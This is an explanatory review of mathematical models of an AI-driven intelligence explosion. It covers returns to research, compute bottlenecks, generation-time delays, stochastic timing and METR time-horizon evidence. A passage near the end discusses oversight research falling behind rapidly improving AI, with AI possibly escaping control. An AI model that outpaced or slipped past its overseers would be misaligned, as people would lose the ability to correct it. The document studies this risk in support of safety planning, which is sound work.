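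Several authors used raw computing power as a substitute for research ability. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows how much this leaves open. The model has no economy, population or capital. AI's level A grows exponentially while human engineers of fixed intelligence I improve it, and hyperbolically once it matches them and takes over:

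dA/dt = kIA while A is below I, then dA/dt = kA^2

Kendiukhov assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months and that a brain has 100 times the power of a leading supercomputer of the time. Under these assumptions, machines match the brain's power in ten years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later, in about 2032.

He offered this date only as an illustration. He cites published estimates of the brain's computing power that run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, which would put the singularity between about 2005 and about 2062. Since it did not happen in 2005, either the lowest estimate is wrong or a computer needs more processing power than a brain to do an engineer's job. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Moravec's calculation, in the 1980s, of the computing power needed to equal a brain. Computers that powerful existed by 2008, but the added power had not made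 them more intelligent.

Better measurements of past progress would not have shown how AI will grow later. While people do the engineering, Kendiukhov's equation gives exponential growth at a rate of k times I, and k can be set to match the past trend whether later growth follows A^2, A log A or something slower. He suggested watching for growth to speed up before machines fully match their engineers. In Moravec's mixed model, that speedup is only 10% seven years before the singularity.

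## Could automated AI research set off an explosion in software alone?

Laboratories now use AI for much of their own research, so modellers have measurements that Solomonoff and Moravec lacked. In most recent models, they also address a narrower question by holding the stock of computers fixed and examining whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They count everything except hardware as software, including training methods, neural network design, data and the tools around a model. They focus on software because its feedback loop is the fastest, as it doesn't require building new factories. Hardware would probably improve as well, so they think an intelligence explosion may be more likely than their analysis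 of software alone implies.

### When does software progress accelerate?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the standard model. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They start from Jones's idea production function, with A for software quality and E for research effort:

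dA/dt = A^(1-β) E^λ

As before, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. Suppose A measures how cheaply a system of a given ability runs. Doubling A then lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k, and

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ-β)

The growth rate is k^λ A^(λ-β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β. Progress accelerates towards a finite-time singularity when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, and slows when they are below 1.

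Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as good, and the same computers can then run four times as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, software becomes only 1.4 times as good, and the workforce grows too little to complete the next doubling of effort as quickly.

The step from A to E is less secure if A measures training efficiency. More efficient training produces a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable.

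### Is r above 1?

Eth and Davidson compared the speed of software progress with the growth of the research workforce. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running language models of equal ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain some of that. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running models. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

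In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made more formal estimates for three fields of AI. They measured effort by the number of papers published each year in the OpenAlex database. For progress, they had only one average growth rate per field instead of yearly figures, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

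Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending. The logarithm of effort then grew by about 1.15 a year, while the logarithm of training efficiency grew by 1.1, equivalent to a threefold increase in efficiency. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

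The table adds three other estimates. One comes from an earlier study of chess programs that Tadepalli cites. Ho and Whitfill consider the chess data much better than the data for other fields, because ratings show how strong the programs were at each date. The ranges are 90% intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 95% intervals for the others.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
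| Language models, number of papers (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision, number of papers (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, number of papers (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Language models, cost of fixed performance against growth in staff (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Language models, efficiency against growth in staff and computing (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | None given |
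| Language models, OpenAI's staff and computing (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | None given |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

The estimates of r based on papers are all above 1, but those based on the laboratories' own staff or computing are all close to 1. Neither measure is clearly better. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision, and counting OpenAI's inputs leaves out the academic research its staff used. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including universities would raise r, because universities' research inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

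Other errors would lower r. Research effort and computing power grew together, so some of the progress that these studies credit to research may have depended on bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains at large scale but small ones at small scale. If progress did depend on bigger computers, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers than it was in the past.

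The evidence therefore makes an r above 1 plausible, but it doesn't make an r below 1 unlikely.

### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill obtained from papers and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies it by about 1.31 (2^0.39). Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings (log₂(10)/0.39).

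They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is one estimate of the current pace. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The infinite series adds up to 4.5/(1 - 0.763), or 19 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. It also notes that if "4.5 months" describes the growth rate on the first day, the equation's solution becomes infinite after 16.65 months, because accelerating growth would then complete the first doubling in 3.9 months. The paper does not offer either figure as a forecast.

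The timetable is less reliable than the estimate of r behind it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hoped that the ratio r = λ/β would be about right even if the separate exponents were not, but the timetable depends on the difference λ - β. If r stayed at 1.39, lowering λ to 1 would delay the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.5 would delay it to 44.

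If r were 0.73, the bottom of the range for computer vision, and β were still 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and the tenth would take two years.

However, these calculations start from today's pace, and full automation might raise the pace immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so progress could jump when automation is complete, even if r is below 1 and the pace then declines.

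The size of the jump depends on how much research can proceed in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Software might also approach its limits before progress became much faster. A tenfold speed-up after 8.5 doublings requires software about 360 times as good as today's. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 after AI takes over the research. If this is even roughly right, the limits would not prevent the speed-up, but the range is a guess.

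### Would experiments run short of computing power?

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a fixed stock of computers might limit even an enormous AI workforce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made research effort depend on computing power and labour. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two.

If σ is above 1, clever researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour helps less, and r has to be above 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. If σ is below 1, the number of computers eventually limits research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider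 implausible.

To estimate σ, they looked at how four AI laboratories responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought so much more of it per employee that their estimate of σ was 2.58. This implies that computing power and labour easily replace each other.

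The second version of their model counts experiments near the size of the leading AI models instead of raw computing power. Because those AI models grew so quickly, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ in this version is -0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

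The data cannot show which version is right. For every company and year, Whitfill and Wu assumed that computing power for research was a third of that used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the second version. Even the 2024 figure is doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to final training runs that year.

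Ho and Whitfill also worked out the middle case, in which σ is 1. With computing's share of research effort at two-thirds, each estimate of r shrinks to a third of its value. Even the estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to 0.6.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, all research inputs grow in proportion to A, and the condition is again that r is above 1. This argument holds only if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly the full size of the leading models, a fixed number of chips allows a fixed number of tests, and more efficient software would make the tested models more capable without adding tests.

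Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. But methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, and a small test can greatly understate an improvement, as happened with the transformer.

A shortage of computing power might still leave room for a large burst of progress. Davidson examines the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* with a formula in which σ is about 0.83. In that formula, unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. If this full speed-up arrived at once, and λ and β were both 1, software would improve 30-fold in about six months, compared with 22 months at today's pace. By then, ideas would have become so much harder to find that growth would have slowed to today's rate, so this burst would not be a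 singularity.

### Data and long training runs

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the Internet to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems more able than themselves. Laboratories have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding, where a model can make many attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. AI research offers similar feedback, since a program can measure whether a change made training faster, whereas biology often requires slow and expensive experiments.

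Software might therefore improve explosively at AI research while other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve AI from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the loop could accelerate even if the broad ones did not. They think an acceleration limited to tasks that are easy to check is more likely in the near term than one across all tasks, though a discovery such as a much faster way of learning could spread the gains to other tasks.

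Training takes time as well as data. The largest training runs can last three months or more, but in the timetable above the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days. Later improvements would have to arrive faster than anyone can now train a new model from scratch. Laboratories could keep improving an existing model with further training, or they could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs, though those gains would then not be available to make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these delays would matter.

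### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The standard model uses a single number for software quality, so enough copies of a weak system can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the research of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His alternative model separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

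Tadepalli's definitions differ slightly from everyday use. If an AI system writes better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable, as Eth and Davidson do. Tadepalli counts this as greater efficiency, because the system could already do the task.

An explosion in his model requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Suppose first that AI becomes ever cheaper but learns no new tasks. Human researchers then hold up the rest of the work. If people do a share h of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output by a factor of at most

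(1/h)^(1/(1-σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 if people do half of the tasks and about 370 if they do a tenth.

If AI learns new tasks but needs just as much computing power to run, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks, so the AI workforce does not grow. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

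Each kind of progress has its own r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divided the yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 in logarithms) by the yearly growth in research staff (0.86), which gives the 1.07 in the table above.

He measured capability using time horizons from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In the data he used, it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of that growth to software. He also looked at how long METR's tasks take people. If research tasks follow the same pattern, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Together, these figures give a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

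Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect scattered published estimates. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws, which suggests that the falling cost of running AI deserves more attention than it gets. But the model leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be the tightest constraint. It also treats better-than-human judgement about what to research as just a gain in efficiency, which may understate its importance.

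Automation could also bring a spurt of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues imagine an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. As in the earlier two-task example, overall efficiency might only double even if that algorithm no longer used any resources. An algorithm may also be close to its natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

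Their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration comes from multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of greater efficiency on capability, and the effect of greater capability on research effort. They estimated the first at 1, because training efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that it rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each additional point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

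The actual figure of about 9% per point is based on reports from Anthropic's staff that using Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high, which would make the average even lower, though recent points may have raised productivity by more than the average.

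### How much AI research have machines taken over?

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company measured this by sorting the work into 378 categories and weighting each by the staff time spent on it.

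Li and colleagues report that OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for every human workday in mid-August 2026. In July, OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI also does some of the work that requires judgement. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. But GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. If time horizons keep doubling about every three months, as Chan and colleagues say they have since 2024, AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

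These figures show how close the laboratories are to full automation, the standard model's starting point. They do not measure r, which describes how much software improves when research effort grows. Progress could slow down in a fully automated laboratory if r is below 1, or accelerate only a little in one where r is well above 1 but people still do half of the work.

The figures also don't measure research effort. An agent may spend a day on something a person would finish in an hour, or on something nobody needed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Computing power also grew over the same period, so better results may not be due to automation.

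Estimating r would require figures for research effort and software efficiency over the same period. Effort would have to include people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last. That computing power was probably small when most of the efficiency estimates were made, but OpenAI's 100-fold rise suggests that research effort is now growing much faster. Unless efficiency is also improving much faster, new data would give a lower r.

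Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of old data. A laboratory could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover, which would show how far good ideas can make up for running fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

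## What do delays, chance and limits do to a predicted singularity?

In the timetable for software, each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. In the equation behind it, every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord argues that equations of this kind make singularities look too easy to reach. AI improves in rounds, and each round takes time because developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one.

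### Improvement in rounds

Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound has to cross the room each time before the microphone can pick it up, so if the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. An engineer can usually ignore steps that short, but a step in AI development may last months or years.

A small calculation shows the difference. If dA/dt = A^2 and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite at t = 1. Now suppose that each round takes one unit of time and adds A^2 at the end:

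A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n^2

The levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is roughly doubly exponential, but A is only 2 when the smooth equation reaches infinity, and it never becomes infinite. A different formula for the gain would not make A infinite either, because after any number of rounds A is the sum of finitely many finite numbers.

Rounds can get shorter, however. Ord writes T_n for the generation time of the nth round and proves that A becomes infinite on a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

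1. The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... add up to a finite total.
2. A grows past every finite level as the rounds continue.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If A has an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it past that limit. If the generation times have a finite total and A has no upper limit, infinitely many rounds finish within that total time, and by then A has passed every finite level.

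Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by a million. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they take two years in total, and capability becomes infinite even if each round adds only one point. A singularity therefore depends much more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much capability each one adds.

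Solomonoff's halving series meets both conditions because its rounds shrink without limit, which real rounds probably can't do. Suppose rounds take 24, 12, 6 and then 3 months, and each doubles capability. The table compares the results if rounds keep halving and if no round can take less than 3 months.

| Month | Capability if rounds keep halving | Capability if rounds take at least 3 months |
|---|---|---|
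| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 |
| 60 | | 512 |
| 72 | | 8,192 |

With the minimum, capability settles into exponential growth of 16-fold a year. After ten years it is more than 500 million times its starting level, but it never becomes infinite.

This limit can be hard to see from doubling times. Suppose that every round takes three months, but the first improves capability twofold, the second fourfold, the third 16-fold and the fourth 256-fold. The average doubling time halves with each round and approaches zero, so growth is super-exponential. But there is no singularity, because each round contains twice as many doublings as the last and so still takes three months.

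Using the standard equation for software, Li and colleagues also find that any fixed delay prevents a blow-up, whatever the value of r. To allow for deployment, they make research effort depend on the AI systems of D months earlier. The size of the AI workforce during any D-month period then depends only on systems that existed before the period began, so software can improve by only a finite amount in that time. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a 100-fold improvement becomes 10,000-fold after one doubling and 100-million-fold after two.

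Their proof doesn't cover a system that also has an instantaneous loop, and some loops in AI development are very quick. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to stop producing improvements soon if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. This seems likely, but it is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

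### Improvements that arrive by chance

Research also depends on luck. In Li and colleagues' main model, which has no delay, useful ideas arrive at random. Each idea multiplies capability by a fixed factor, and the average arrival rate is proportional to A^0.39, so each idea makes later ones come sooner. A singularity is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but the model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one.

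The results below start from the pace used in the earlier timetable, equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Li and colleagues offer them as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

| Effect of each idea on capability | Average wait for the singularity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
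| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Good and bad luck average out when progress consists of many small ideas. If progress instead consists of a few breakthroughs, most of the uncertainty comes from how long the first ones take.

In this model, a forecast's absolute error shrinks as the date approaches, but its error relative to the time remaining does not. Each idea speeds up all later ones by the same factor, so the rest of the process is always a faster copy of the whole. If each idea doubles capability, the standard deviation is 37% of the expected time remaining, or about seven months when 19 months remain and seven days when 19 days remain. This is true even for a forecaster who knows every constant in the equation.

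This makes it hard to prepare in time. Suppose a safety measure takes a year to put in place and has to be ready before the singularity with 95% probability. Li and colleagues calculate that work on it must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, when it would already be too late to begin.

Forecasters don't know the constants, which adds a different kind of uncertainty. The wait grows without limit as r falls towards 1, so if r might lie just above 1, the average wait is infinite, even though a singularity is certain to come. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a spread of values that matches one published range for r, 0.73 to 2.09, and gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

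### How soon could anyone notice?

Li and colleagues also calculate how many ideas an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. Their observer knows the starting rate, sees the exact wait before each idea, and has to choose between a constant arrival rate and one particular rate of acceleration. Let ℓ be the amount by which each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. When ℓ is small, the number of ideas needed is approximately

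n = (12z^2)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. For a 5% chance of either mistake, z is 1.645 and the top of the fraction is 3.19. If each idea improves capability by 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × log(1.1), or 0.037, and the bottom is 0.111. The observer therefore needs about 29 ideas, and the exact minimum is 30.

By the thirtieth idea, capability has grown about 17-fold and new ideas arrive three times as fast as at the start. On average, 11.4 months have passed and 5.6 remain before the singularity. If each idea doubles capability, nine ideas are enough, but they take 17.3 months on average and leave only 1.7. Large breakthroughs thus make the date less predictable and leave less warning.

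A real observer would do worse, because nobody sees every useful idea or knows the starting rate exactly. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty when it looked for acceleration in measures of AI capability. It found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. A change would have been hard to detect on another benchmark, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

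### The choice of measure

Observers also have to decide what to measure. The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as the earlier chess ratings showed. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those on a thermometer.

Ord shows that a singularity depends less on this choice of measure than super-exponential growth does. If A follows e^(t^2), it grows super-exponentially, but its logarithm, t^2, does not. If A goes to infinity on some date, however, so does its logarithm. The choice still matters when one measure can rise forever while another has a maximum, as with the time between a machine's failures and its reliability in the earlier example.

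Ord applies this point to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which is to time skilled people on mostly software tasks and fit a curve to the AI system's success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

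The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), and an exponential fitted that record much better than a hyperbola. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Growth has clearly sped up, but two doubling times are too few to show whether it will keep speeding up.

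A simplified example shows how the horizon could become infinite. Suppose a model has a 97.5% chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work without a fatal mistake. Its 50% horizon is then about 27 hours. At 99.75% the horizon is 277 hours, and at 100% it is infinite. A model at 100% is perfectly reliable at one kind of task, but it may still be unable to learn from experience or do original work. A long horizon also doesn't imply short generation times, because it measures the length of a task and not the speed of development.

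Models perform much worse outside that kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on real research, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

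Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. The evidence supports the first claim better than it supports the idea that real progress is slow. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizon estimates also depend on how they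 are calculated. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, equivalent to about five weeks of progress at the current pace.

### Ceilings and speed limits

Even with a perfect measure, we could not tell where growth will stop. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since a perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn some things and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Resources might impose a lower ceiling, because the solar system has only one star and expanding beyond it would be slow.

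Other limits may be much closer. The best possible silicon chip could be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network far worse than the best program for the same computer. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down. The first AI system in the chain might have flaws that stop it from getting near any of these limits. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and there is no reason to assume either would come close to omniscience.

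Growth can also meet a limit on speed before it meets one on capability. Once rounds can get no shorter, capability grows exponentially if each round multiplies it by the same factor, and in a straight line if each round adds the same amount. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and describes an explosion in four phases:

- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
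- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Rounds approach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, at a machine pace.
- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Phase 1 may have begun. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and concluded, with low confidence, that there was no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months.

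Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The figures would also fit a one-time speed-up from a useful new tool. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that doubling the pace without running short of computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but he says that a shortage could still appear later and that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

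People could also slow the process deliberately. Li and colleagues consider a laboratory that moves some of its AI workforce from capability research to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only postpones the singularity. With the values of λ and β used earlier, preventing it would require a growing share, reaching 47% when capability is ten times its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times. Even that might not keep AI under control. In one of their examples, capability grows only exponentially and nearly the whole workforce ends up on oversight, but oversight keeps falling further behind because research on it gets harder so quickly.

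### How far could a bounded explosion go?

Supporters of hyperbolic models can accept all these limits and still argue that a finite explosion might cover many orders of magnitude. Ord agrees that even if a hyperbola fits for only a short time before the ceiling takes effect, capability could rise enormously in that time.

How much of the rise the hyperbola would cover depends on how quickly rounds shrink. Suppose again that each round doubles capability and takes at least three months, but add a ceiling at about a million times the starting level, or 20 doublings. If rounds take 24, 12, 6 and then 3 months, growth speeds up during only the first three doublings. The other 17 take three months each, which is ordinary exponential growth, and capability nears the ceiling in a little under eight years. If each round is instead 10% shorter than the one before, growth speeds up through all 20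 doublings, so the super-exponential model fits this explosion better, even though it takes more than 17 years.

The reply also depends on the limit being high, and nobody has measured that limit. A millionfold gain in efficiency might not make AI comparably more capable. Ord points out that even with unlimited computing power, present designs might fail at tasks where no program can score the answer.

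But even an explosion that covers few orders of magnitude can be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, even though the shape of the curve would not change. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The minimum length of a round can greatly affect how much capability grows, even when it rules out a singularity. In the example without a ceiling, capability reached 512 by month 60 because rounds could not take less than three months. If rounds had kept halving in length until they took a week, capability would have reached about 10^18 by then.
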